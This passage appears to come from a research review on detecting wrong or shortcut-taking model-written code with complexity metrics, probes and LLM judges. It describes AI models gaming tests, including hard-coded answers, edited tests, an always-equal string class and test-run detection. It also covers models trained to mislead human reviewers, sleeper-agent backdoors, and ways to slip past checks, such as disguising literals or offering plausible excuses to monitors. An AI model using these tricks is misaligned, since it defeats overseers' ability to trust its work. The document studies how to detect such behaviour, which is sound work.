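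Xie and colleagues propose a metric of their own, LM-CC. It divides a program into units, partly at points where a language model finds the next word or symbol hard to predict, and then computes

LM-CC = 0.8 × total branching + 0.2 × total nesting level

where both totals are over all the units. Its partial correlations with success range from −0.92 to −0.97. But the team chose the ingredients and the weights using the same three tasks, so a test on new tasks would probably give lower figures. Computing the metric also requires running a language model over the code, which gives up much of the speed that makes static metrics attractive.

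*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern when models read code rather than write it. Two models predicted the output of Python functions, and they were more often wrong on functions with more branching and higher cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume. The models also had more trouble answering questions about edge cases than about a function's purpose.

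Neither paper tests metrics as warning signs in model-written code. When a model has to repair or explain a program, that program is part of the task, so its complexity measures how hard the task is. A developer could use it to predict which requests are likely to go wrong, but it doesn't describe the model's answer.

### Hard tasks and strong models

Task difficulty, like length, is a confounder. If harder problems need longer solutions, failing programs will be longer on average even if length is unrelated to whether a particular attempt succeeds.

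In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured the code of reference solutions to 865 tasks and counted how many of six models failed each task. Their metrics therefore describe the tasks, not the code the models wrote. On LiveCodeBench, more models failed the tasks with longer and more complex reference solutions, and a single metric explained up to 32% of the variation in failures.

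On HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench-Hard, the link was weak and not statistically significant. Results vary little across the HumanEval and MBPP tasks, because all six models solved 113 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 318 of the 378 MBPP tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, all six failed 76 of the 148 tasks, often because the description was vague and the test too strict. The reference solutions for LiveCodeBench are also much longer, averaging 30 lines compared with 6 for HumanEval. Difficulty is therefore most likely to distort a comparison on benchmarks like LiveCodeBench, where the tasks vary widely.

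Tasks also strongly influence the complexity of the code models write. Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, gave the same 85 C# tasks to four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between any two models, the cyclomatic complexity of solutions correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. If a program's complexity is the sum of a part that depends on the task and an independent part that depends on the model, and both models' solutions vary equally, the correlation is the task's share of the variation, here about two-thirds. The team recommends comparing complexity only between solutions to the same task.

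In their data, correctness also had almost no correlation with any other metric, with every coefficient below 0.18 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that the metrics can't identify wrong code, because only 16 of the 340 programs failed.

Research on code smells, patterns that suggest poor design, gives mixed evidence on whether task difficulty affects code metrics. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025), smells increased with the complexity of the reference solution, for both human and model-written programs. *PROBE* (2026), which tested models in several programming languages, found no clear effect of difficulty on code quality and attributed the apparent trends at high difficulty to small samples. The strength of this effect may depend on the benchmark and the language.

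In Huang's pooled data, failing programs were shorter than passing ones. Difficulty alone can't explain this, since it should make failing programs longer. The likely explanation is a second confounder, the strength of the model. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), a study done for Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube, compared five models on 4,442 Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most code, about 83 lines per task, and passed most often (77%). OpenCoder-8B wrote the least, about 27 lines per task, and passed least often (60%). The other three models fell between them in the same order on both measures.

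When researchers pool programs from strong and weak models, many of the passing programs come from strong models that write long code, and many of the failing ones come from weak models that write short code. This tends to make passing programs look longer, while differences in task difficulty tend to make failing programs look longer. The result depends on which of these factors the researchers hold fixed.

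| Comparison | Same model | Same difficulty | Longer or more complex code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepidband and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | yes | no | failing |
| Sepidband and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | no | passing, on several metrics |
| Huang and colleagues, all programs | no | no | passing |
| Huang and colleagues, by model and level | yes | roughly | failing, for most models |

This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from averages, and neither difficulty nor pooling explains the exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sorting problems into only three levels also leaves large differences in difficulty among the hard ones, so the longer failing programs in the last row could still come from the hardest problems.

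### Comparing answers to the same problem

Comparing passing and failing programs for the same problem completely removes the effect of difficulty. In the table's invented example, one model makes ten attempts at each of three problems. The table shows two cases with the same passing programs but failing programs of different lengths.

| Problem | Passing programs | Failing programs, case A | Failing programs, case B |
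|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 12 lines | 1 of 12 lines | 1 of 10 lines |
| Medium | 5 of 25 lines | 5 of 25 lines | 5 of 22 lines |
| Hard | 1 of 50 lines | 9 of 50 lines | 9 of 45 lines |
| Average length | 18.9 lines | 39.1 lines | 35.0 lines |
| AUC of length, all problems pooled | | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| AUC of length, within problems | | 0.5 | 0 |

In case A, the failing programs are about twice as long as the passing ones on average, and the pooled AUC of 0.86 would be excellent for a defect predictor. But for any single problem, the failing and passing programs have the same length, so length can be used to identify the hard problem but not which attempts at it failed.

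In case B, the relation reverses, and every failing program is shorter than the passing solutions to its problem, perhaps because the model left out a step. The pooled AUC is still 0.76 because the 45-line failures on the hard problem are longer than all the passing programs for the two easier problems. Someone who chose the shorter of a passing and a failing attempt at the same problem would pick the failing one every time.

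A metric that only picks out hard tasks might still help a reviewer who has a hundred programs for a hundred different tasks, since more of the mistakes are in the hard ones. The reviewer could also find the hard tasks in other ways, such as by asking the model to attempt each task several times and seeing how often its answers disagree. But a developer choosing the best of several attempts at one task needs a metric that separates right from wrong among programs for the same task. So does reinforcement learning of the kind that Amazon used for Rufus-Air, where the algorithm compares each program with other attempts at the same problem.

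Neither Sepidband's nor Huang's team compared passing and failing programs written for the same problem. Sepidband and colleagues fitted their formula to solutions of many different problems, so its accuracy could have come partly or wholly from separating hard problems from easy ones. Ghalandarian and colleagues compared the complexity of different models' code on the same task, but not that of passing and failing programs within a task. Jiang and colleagues did compare programs within each problem, but they were looking for programs that game their tests, not honest mistakes. They could use only 239 of their 315 test problems, because the rest didn't have both gaming and non-gaming programs.

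No published study seems to have done the same for honest mistakes with general complexity metrics, although the data already exist. LiveCodeBench's archive has ten programs for each model and problem, and Huang's team measured only the first. Where some of the ten pass and others fail, model strength and problem difficulty are the same for all ten, so neither could explain a consistent difference in length or nesting between the passing and failing programs.

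## Code that misleads reviewers, by accident of training or on purpose

Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained with a weak reward, reviewers approved its wrong programs more often. These programs also had more branches and fewer helper functions (small functions that each do part of the job). This result is the main source of the idea that misleading code has a recognizable structure that a static metric might detect.

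### A model rewarded for passing two easy tests

The team first trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters, to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, judged by how often its earlier programs had passed them. This reward was a fairly good stand-in for a hurried reviewer. It correlated at 0.59 with real reviewers' verdicts, while full correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. The reviewers' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

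Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from the model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned the most for correct verdicts they were certain about. The team counted a program as correct only if it passed all its APPS tests.

| | Before training | After training |
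|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that reviewers approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on these programs.

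The approval figures cover only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 of the 250 judging by the sampling method. The 18-point increase is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample that size. But a comparison of each reviewer's error rate before and after was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

The reviewers' tests and notes suggest why they approved more wrong programs. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while the trained model's sometimes passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its programs were also harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on their tests.

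In one of the paper's examples, the program must determine, for each of several ranges, whether an array of 1s and −1s can be rearranged so that the numbers in the range add up to zero. Both versions of the model got it wrong. A correct solution is short, because it only has to check that the range has an even length and that the array has enough 1s and enough −1s to fill half the range with each.

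```python
n, m = map(int, input().split())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
pairs = min(a.count(1), a.count(-1))
for _ in range(m):
    l, r = map(int, input().split())
    length = r - l + 1
    print(int(length % 2 == 0 and length <= 2 * pairs))
```

The table compares this solution with the two wrong programs, counting decisions by Radon's rules.

| Program | Source lines | Decisions | Deepest nesting | Helper functions | Tests passed |
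|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 58.3% |
| After training | 24 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 26.8% |
| Correct solution | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | all |

The reviewers could see the mistake in the earlier program's helper function but struggled to follow the later program's nested loops. A metric would have worked well here, since the program with the most decisions also fails the most tests. But the team picked this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how often the pattern holds.

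### What the complexity result leaves open

The structural finding compares the average for wrong programs from the trained model with the average for wrong programs from the earlier model. The paper doesn't report a detector built on either metric. It also doesn't compare right and wrong programs from the same model, which is the comparison a reviewer needs. The invented figures below show two situations that would fit the published result.

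| Average cyclomatic complexity | Wrong, before training | Wrong, after training | Right, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Case B | 5 | 8 | 5 |

In case A, training made all the model's code more complex, so high complexity would be a sign that a program came from the trained model, but not that it was wrong. A metric could help find the wrong programs only in case B.

The two structural differences may overlap, because merging a helper into the main function raises that function's cyclomatic complexity, just as splitting the exam-score function lowered it. The paper doesn't specify whether complexity is measured per function or per program, so some of the increase could come from the missing helpers. In the array example, though, the total number of decisions also rose, from five to nine.

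This would be fairly easy to settle. The team has released the trained model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and the APPS programming problems are public. A researcher could generate several programs for each problem, run all the tests, and compare the complexity of the passing and failing programs.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model that earned its reward only by passing all of a problem's tests. Its programs became more accurate, and the reviewers' approval of wrong programs rose much less than it had with the weak reward. The weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably taught the first model to mislead. The paper gives no complexity figures for the second model, so we don't know whether a better reward would also have kept the code simpler.

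### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training code. Their main objections concern the paper's other task, in which a model answers questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 89% of them insufficient to determine the answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, never received the story. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to argue persuasively.

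The critics reran one of the paper's two versions of this task. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original result. The critics didn't test whether the new model or the new prompts made the difference, and they didn't repeat the study with human reviewers.

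They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, but they found similar problems in its code. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit may have led the model to write denser code, which people find harder to read.

This could explain the missing helper functions, because defining and calling a helper takes extra tokens. It explains the higher complexity less well, since extra branches take tokens too. The experiment with the full set of tests is also evidence against this explanation. That run probably had the same limits, and if it did, the limits alone weren't enough to make reviewers approve many more wrong programs. The critics themselves wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programming, and that more analysis would help.

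According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real reviewers also work with limited information. The team also said that truncating long inputs is common in popular training software, and that it had never prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention the truncation, and that a company training a real model would treat it as a serious bug.

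Both sides accept that training a model to win people's approval can teach it to mislead them, but they disagree about how strong this effect is in ordinary training. For code, the result of 29.6% against 47.9% still stands, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with complete problem descriptions and a higher limit on program length.

### Code structure after newer training runs

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code. Kadam describes ways reinforcement learning could make code longer, but notes that researchers haven't studied them directly in relation to code quality. Kadam also found no direct measurement of whether models that reason longer write longer programs. One study Kadam cites found that code by AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python projects, but it compared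 models with people rather than one model before and after training.

One of the possible causes is a bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give a version of its formula that averages over the tokens of each attempt. Leaving out some details, the push that training gives to each token is

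push per token = A / L

where A is how far the attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and L is the attempt's length in tokens. A wrong attempt with A = −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.0025 if it is 400 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. For right answers the effect is reversed, and short ones get the stronger encouragement.

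This bias could make wrong answers longer than right answers to the same problem, which is the difference a within-problem comparison is meant to detect. But L covers the whole response, including any reasoning before the code, so the wrong answers might contain longer explanations but programs of the usual length. Some newer versions of the algorithm also remove the division by length.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make output longer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write code with proofs that a computer can check. On one benchmark, the average response fell from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300. The untrained model had spent many tokens restating the task and describing its plans, neither of which raised the reward.

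*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured the tests that a coding agent writes to check its own work. When reinforcement learning started from the base model, the tests shrank from 42 lines to 39, while the median number of checks in each test rose from 0 to 5. When the model had first learned from examples, the tests shrank from 42 lines to 33, and the median rose from 0 to 11. A drop in length therefore isn't necessarily a sign that a model is leaving things out.

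Whether training makes output longer or shorter seems to depend on the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that some combinations of rewards produced much longer output with no gain in accuracy. On one benchmark, the most accurate combination for training problems of medium difficulty averaged 122 tokens, while others averaged as many as 190. Robeyns and Aitchison found that adding a code-quality score to the reward made programs shorter on average.

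A rise in code length or complexity during training is therefore a reason to check what the reward encourages, but it isn't evidence that any particular program is wrong. These measurements are mostly of length, and an average over all of a model's output can't show whether its correct and incorrect programs have become easier to tell apart.

### Flaws planted on purpose

A model may also write flawed code deliberately, for example because somebody trained it to. Complexity is supposed to predict faults because programmers make mistakes in code they struggle to understand, but the author of a deliberate flaw may understand the code well. The flaw can therefore be in a short, simple function as easily as in a long one.

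A planted flaw also doesn't need extra code. In the exam-score example, changing one character made the function return the wrong count and left all nine metrics the same. Metrics could help if an author planting a flaw also made the surrounding code hard to follow, but the author doesn't have to do that.

The closest large body of evidence concerns vulnerabilities in human-written software. Most of these are presumably honest mistakes, but like planted flaws, they can leave a program open to attack even when it works normally and passes its tests. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues tried to predict which files in Firefox and in Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel contained known vulnerabilities, using 28 metrics of the code's complexity, its change history and the developers who had worked on it. Fewer than 1.4% of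 the files in either project were vulnerable.

Predictors that could use all three kinds of metric flagged over 80% of the vulnerable files, with a false-alarm rate below 25%. These rates are slightly better than those in the NASA experiment on ordinary faults. But because vulnerable files were rare, fewer than 5% of the flagged files had a known vulnerability. In one Firefox release, the predictor flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files. The team estimates that one security engineer, inspecting one file a day, would need more than seven years to inspect them all.

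Complexity metrics alone did worse. The team had set a target of at least 70% recall with a false-alarm rate of at most 25%. Predictors based on complexity met it in more than half of 80 trials on Firefox, but in none of 100 on the Linux kernel. They also saved reviewers little reading. The files they flagged in Firefox contained 74% to 85% of all the lines of code, since complex files tend to be long. At best, this was 7% less code than a reviewer would have to read to find as many vulnerable files by choosing at random, and in one case it was 3% more.

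This study also shows why a detector needs more than a difference in averages. In each project, 27 of the 28 metrics differed significantly between vulnerable files and the rest. But many non-vulnerable files had values in the range typical of vulnerable ones, so the predictors raised many false alarms. The higher average complexity that Wen and colleagues reported could hide a similar overlap.

A later study by Weissberg and colleagues found similar results on a much larger collection. Its 23 metrics matched the best language model at finding vulnerable functions, and the best single metric was the number of local variables. Eight metrics each reached more than 75% of the full set's score when used alone, and removing any one metric from the set made no significant difference. The metrics therefore contain much the same information, and a lot of it is probably about size. Two security scanners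 that search code for known dangerous patterns reached an F1 score of 14.2% at best, compared with 20.3% for the metrics.

Vulnerabilities may be much more common in code written by AI agents. Kadam found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects. If a predictor kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on such code, a much larger share of its warnings would be correct. But predictors often fail on new projects, so this needs testing. None of these studies measures how well metrics detect flaws a model planted deliberately.

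### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of them had helped train to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They took two short exchanges in which the assistant gave opposite answers to a question about whether it was helpful, and subtracted the model's internal values for one from those for the other. They used the difference to score the model's state while it wrote a program, and the scores separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUC of 99.3%.

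Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to their reward-trained model, but it did little better than guessing, even after they tried to improve it by training a small neural network on the model's internal values. They also tested many settings and reported only the best result, which makes the failure more convincing.

The difference probably comes from how the two models learned to write flawed code. The trigger switches the sleeper agent between two modes, and the probe may be detecting that switch rather than any knowledge of a particular flaw. The reward-trained model had no trigger, and it may have written its right and wrong programs in much the same internal state. This result comes from one small model, and a better probe might find something this one missed. But it shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on deliberately planted flaws and almost useless on misleading code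 that emerged from a weak reward.

Static metrics could have the opposite weakness, sometimes detecting the reward-trained model's tangled code but never a small planted flaw. Researchers could test this by comparing the size and complexity of the sleeper agent's flawed and sound programs for the same tasks, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

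## Catching hard-coded answers and altered tests from the code alone

General metrics such as length and nesting depth use only the program. A check built for a known shortcut can also compare the program with the test file, without running either. This makes such checks very accurate at finding hard-coded answers and altered tests, but a check for one is of little use against the other.

### Expected answers in the program

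A literal is a value that appears directly in the code, such as `30` or `"yes"`. A program that returns memorized answers usually has to contain them as literals. A tool can therefore list the outputs that the visible tests expect and compute

share = expected outputs that appear as literals in the program / all expected outputs

In the earlier example, the visible tests for the second-largest value expect 2, 30 and 5. The table compares the three wrong programs with a correct one.

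| Program | Cyclomatic complexity | Expected outputs found as literals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution using `set()` | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Plain sort | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Neighbour check | 4 | 1 of 3 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the same for the lookup table and the correct solution, but the literal check distinguishes them. The other three programs match one output by coincidence because they use `[-2]` to pick the second-to-last value of a sorted list. Small numbers like 2 are common in honest code, so a match on a long number or an unusual string is better evidence of hard-coding.

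Even many matches don't prove that a program takes a shortcut. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents contest problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. One program contains eight specific outputs, some of them more than 15 digits long. It computes the answer properly, then uses the list to print it with the number of decimal places that the tests require. A GPT-5 judge flagged this program, but the human reviewers did not count it as a shortcut.

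### Tests before and after

A model with permission to edit the tests doesn't need to put any answers in its program. The simplest check for this is whether the test file has changed, but that also flags a model that only adds a comment or adjusts the spacing. A more precise check parses both versions into abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code and leave out comments and layout. Suppose a model makes this change:

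```python
# original test
assert second_largest([7, 7, 4]) == 4

# final test
assert second_largest([7, 7, 4]) == 7
```

In both trees, the assertion compares a function call with a number. Only the number differs, so the tool can report that an expected output changed from 4 to 7. The plain sort, which returns 7, now passes the test.

Jiang and colleagues turned such comparisons into 15 features. Seven record the kind of edit, such as a formatting change, a weakened set of test cases or a file that no longer parses. Another seven are counts, such as how many cases the model removed or added. The last records whether an edit left the tests at least as strong as before. Some visible tests had deliberately wrong expected answers, so the features also distinguish correcting a bad test from changing a good one.

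The team used seven more features for the solution:

- the share of visible expected outputs that appear as literals
- the share of visible inputs that appear as literals
- whether the program reads its input at all
- the number of statements that print a literal
- the number of comparisons with a literal
- the number of branches
- the program's length

Only the last two are general metrics. The team used logistic regression to combine the features, as many defect predictors do.

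### Testing the features on 173,561 trajectories

The data come from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, working on programming-contest problems. Each trajectory records up to three rounds in which the model wrote code and received test results. The model could edit the tests in one setting but not in the other. The team released 173,561 trajectories.

GPT-5.4 assigned 136,900 of the trajectories to categories such as honest but wrong, hard-coded output or test tampering. The other 36,661 had failed the visible tests without changing them, so the team labelled these trajectories honest by rule. When GPT-5.4 judged a random sample of 901 of these, it found only five shortcuts. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, also labelled 305 trajectories without seeing the existing labels, and 97.0% of the labels matched.

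The team trained its detectors on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others, where about a fifth of the trajectories contained a shortcut. The table shows the within-problem AUC. The overall figures are averages over 155 problems with editable tests and 84 with read-only tests.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the model's final response | 0.34 | 0.216 | 0.577 |
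| Whether the test file changed | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 15 test-edit features | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 solution features | 0.74 | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| All 22 static features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B asked to judge the files | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Best single detector using internal states | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features plus internal states | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

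The detectors that use Qwen3-8B's internal states need access to the model, while the 22 static features need only the final files and the original tests.

The first row is the experiment's closest test of a general metric alone. It measures the length of the whole response, including any explanation around the code. Where the model could edit the tests, shortcuts were shorter than honest work in about 78% of comparisons. One reason is that a model can empty the test file in very little text. Of 4,292 trajectories examined in which the model emptied or gutted the tests without offering any solution, 95.5% were shortcuts.

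Flagging short responses instead of long ones would raise the AUC from 0.216 to 0.784 when the model can edit the tests. When the tests are read-only, it would give an AUC of 0.423, slightly worse than guessing. A rule based on length would therefore have to flag short responses when the model can edit the tests and long ones when it can't.

How well the specific features work also depends on whether the model can edit the tests. The 15 test-edit features score exactly 0.500 on read-only tests because the test file cannot change, so their values are the same for every trajectory. The seven solution features reach only 0.614 on editable tests, where 98.2% of the shortcuts changed the tests and most did not need hard-coded answers. The full set of 22 works in both settings because it includes features for both kinds of shortcut and the team trained it on examples of both.

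### What the AUC leaves out

The 22 features caught 74.6% of the shortcuts with one threshold for all problems, set to flag 1% of honest trajectories. Recall rose to 93.6% at a 5% false alarm rate and fell to 44.0% at 0.1%. Adding the internal states raised recall at the 1% rate to 99.3%.

An AUC of 0.985 is compatible with missing a quarter of the shortcuts because the AUC compares trajectories only within a problem, while a single threshold has to work for every problem. If a problem's answers are small numbers, for example, its honest programs may contain several of them by coincidence and score higher than shortcuts on another problem.

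Test results could also distort the comparison. With read-only tests, most shortcuts passed the visible tests and most honest attempts failed, so a detector could do fairly well just by recognizing code that passes. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only trajectories that passed. The 22 features still scored 0.986 with read-only tests and 0.969 with editable ones, though the second figure comes from only 17 problems. This comparison is more useful to a developer who already rejects every program that fails its tests.

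The choice of training labels matters as much as the choice of features. The detectors described above were trained to recognize any shortcut attempt, successful or not. The team also trained the 22-feature detector to recognize only successful shortcuts, meaning those that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. In the setting with editable tests, this change lowered its AUC for detecting all attempts from 0.991 to 0.246. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in that setting were successful. The new labels grouped the other 2,145 with honest work, and the detector learned to rank them as less suspicious than honest work.

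The team repeated the editable-test experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model from Meta. The 22 static features scored 0.995, and checking only whether the test file had changed scored 0.942. Adding internal states lowered the score slightly, to 0.987. Nearly all of Llama's shortcuts (2,506 of 2,529) were altered tests, so this run provides almost no evidence about detecting hard-coded answers.

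Because the team also trained new detectors on Llama's trajectories, the result shows that the method works on a second model, but not that a detector trained on Qwen's code would work on Llama's. Developers should test a detector on a new model's code before relying on it there, as they should with a defect predictor on a new project.

### Why the scores may be too high

The prompts encouraged shortcuts by telling the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs for recognized inputs would count as success. When the team removed this permission from the read-only prompt, the share of trajectories with shortcuts fell from about 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, the share stayed high, at 19.5% compared with 16.3% before. The model therefore often changed the tests without any encouragement, but rarely hard-coded answers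 unless the prompt allowed it.

Jiang and colleagues found that their internal-state detectors still ranked shortcuts well above honest work on these new trajectories, but they did not report the same test for the static features. The read-only sample had only 37 shortcuts on 10 problems, too few for a precise estimate.

Shortcuts that a model learns in training may differ more. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that detectors trained on prompted shortcuts often fail on shortcuts that arise during reinforcement learning.

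The score of 0.988 may also be high partly because the detector and the judge relied on the same evidence. GPT-5.4, the judge, received the same syntax-tree comparison that supplies the 15 test-edit features. The labels are unlikely to be badly wrong, since the annotator in the human audit agreed with 93.3% of the test-tampering labels checked. But five of the nine disagreements in the whole audit concerned test edits that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts. Shared evidence is less of a problem for the solution features because the judge read the programs and tests but did not receive the literal counts.

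With read-only tests, 93% of the shortcut programs also had a comment that named the shortcut, which suggests that the model wasn't trying to hide what it did. The literal checks don't need these comments. A program could avoid the checks by writing 30 as `6 * 5` or by reading the answer from the test file at run time.

### Shortcuts that leave other traces

Some shortcuts involve neither altered tests nor memorized answers. *ImpossibleBench* includes a case in which GPT-5 returned a special object that counted as equal to any string. A simplified version needs only a few lines:

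```python
class Answer(str):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A function that returns its result as an `Answer` will pass every test that compares the result with an expected string. In another case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times it had been called and returned a different result the second time, because the test required two different answers to the same question.

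Different models also tend to take different shortcuts. On one set of impossible software-repair tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder altered the tests in more than 79% of their successful shortcuts. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix, with each of four methods making up more than 14%. A check for altered tests would therefore catch most of the shortcuts by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss many by GPT-5 and o3. A developer who switches models may have to add checks, even if the tasks stay the same.

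A tool can also search for the patterns in Yao and colleagues' checklist, which include code that looks for signs of a test run, such as the environment variable `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST`, and code that reads the test files while running. If the code seems to treat one input specially, a reviewer changes that input slightly and runs the program again. A lookup table would probably fail on the changed input, while a general solution should still work.

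Such patterns can be innocent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instructs a model judge to count stored values as a shortcut if they make a function return different results for the same input. The instructions allow memoization, which saves time by storing earlier results without changing them. Both can involve a dictionary outside the function, so a tool that only looks for stored values would not distinguish between them.

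Developers can use simple rules to select cases for a later decision, as *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, does. Under its rules, weakening an existing test or marking it to be skipped counts as evidence of a shortcut. Downloading anything from a code-hosting site only sends the case for further examination, since an agent may have a good reason to do that.

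Checking for changes to test files can also flag correct code. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the test script in at least five runs after its program had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up temporary files. In another run, the agent removed the script's time limit, which Gabor and colleagues counted as a shortcut. The check flags all these runs, although every program in them was correct.

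Whether such flags are false alarms depends on what the developer wants to detect. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a forbidden test edit as a shortcut even if the final answer is right. This definition makes sense for someone monitoring an agent's conduct, but it would add false alarms for someone looking only for wrong programs.

Other shortcuts leave no trace in the final files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that can find answers in a project's stored history or on the network. If an agent copies the official fix from there, the final code may look exactly like an honest repair, and a detector would need the agent's command log to tell the two apart. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes HackBench, a benchmark in which a language model must identify the commands that carried out a shortcut. In one case, an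 agent sped up a language-model server by returning dummy text whenever a speed test was running.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can read the code, the task and the log together, so it could in principle detect shortcuts that nobody has written a rule for. Its accuracy varies widely between benchmarks.

Model judges can be very good at catching shortcuts on contest problems. Gabor and colleagues compared several of them with human reviewers on 308 runs by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the runs contained only 12 confirmed shortcuts, and the reviewers read in full only the runs that an automatic check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest.

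Shortcuts are harder to catch in larger projects. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, acting as monitors, caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on software repairs that could involve several files. Some of the missed shortcuts came with a plausible excuse. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated option names in a database tool, but a faulty test required the old ones. The model wrote code that preferred the old names and described this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

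Deshpande and colleagues built a harder benchmark, TRACE, to cover many kinds of shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 generated long conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers checked them. The final set has 517 conversations, 249 of them without a shortcut. GPT-5.2 got the best score, the 63% mentioned earlier, when it could compare several conversations, but scored 45% when it judged them one at a time. This score is the average of the F1 scores for shortcuts and for honest work, not the share of shortcuts found, although the paper calls it a detection rate. A coin toss would score about 50% on the full set.

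A model can score low on this measure because it is too cautious about flagging shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms when judging single conversations but missed many shortcuts. The models were much better at identifying mechanical shortcuts, such as altered tests, than ones that depended on context, such as misuse of a tool or of leaked information. Static features may well have the same weakness, since Jiang's team designed theirs for altered tests and hard-coded answers. Nobody seems to have published scores for these features on TRACE.

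Newer results look better overall but show a similar gap. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public data sets of shortcuts and tested six inexpensive models on about 5,000 examples from six of the data sets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962. The four strongest models tested on all six data sets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, the two with long records of agents using tools, than on the other four. The data sets differ in many ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause.

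The overall AUC also hides some of this variation. Pooling sources inflates it, as pooling easy and hard programming problems does, though much less here. When Quan and colleagues computed the AUC separately for each source and averaged the results, Qwen's score fell from 0.962 to 0.943.

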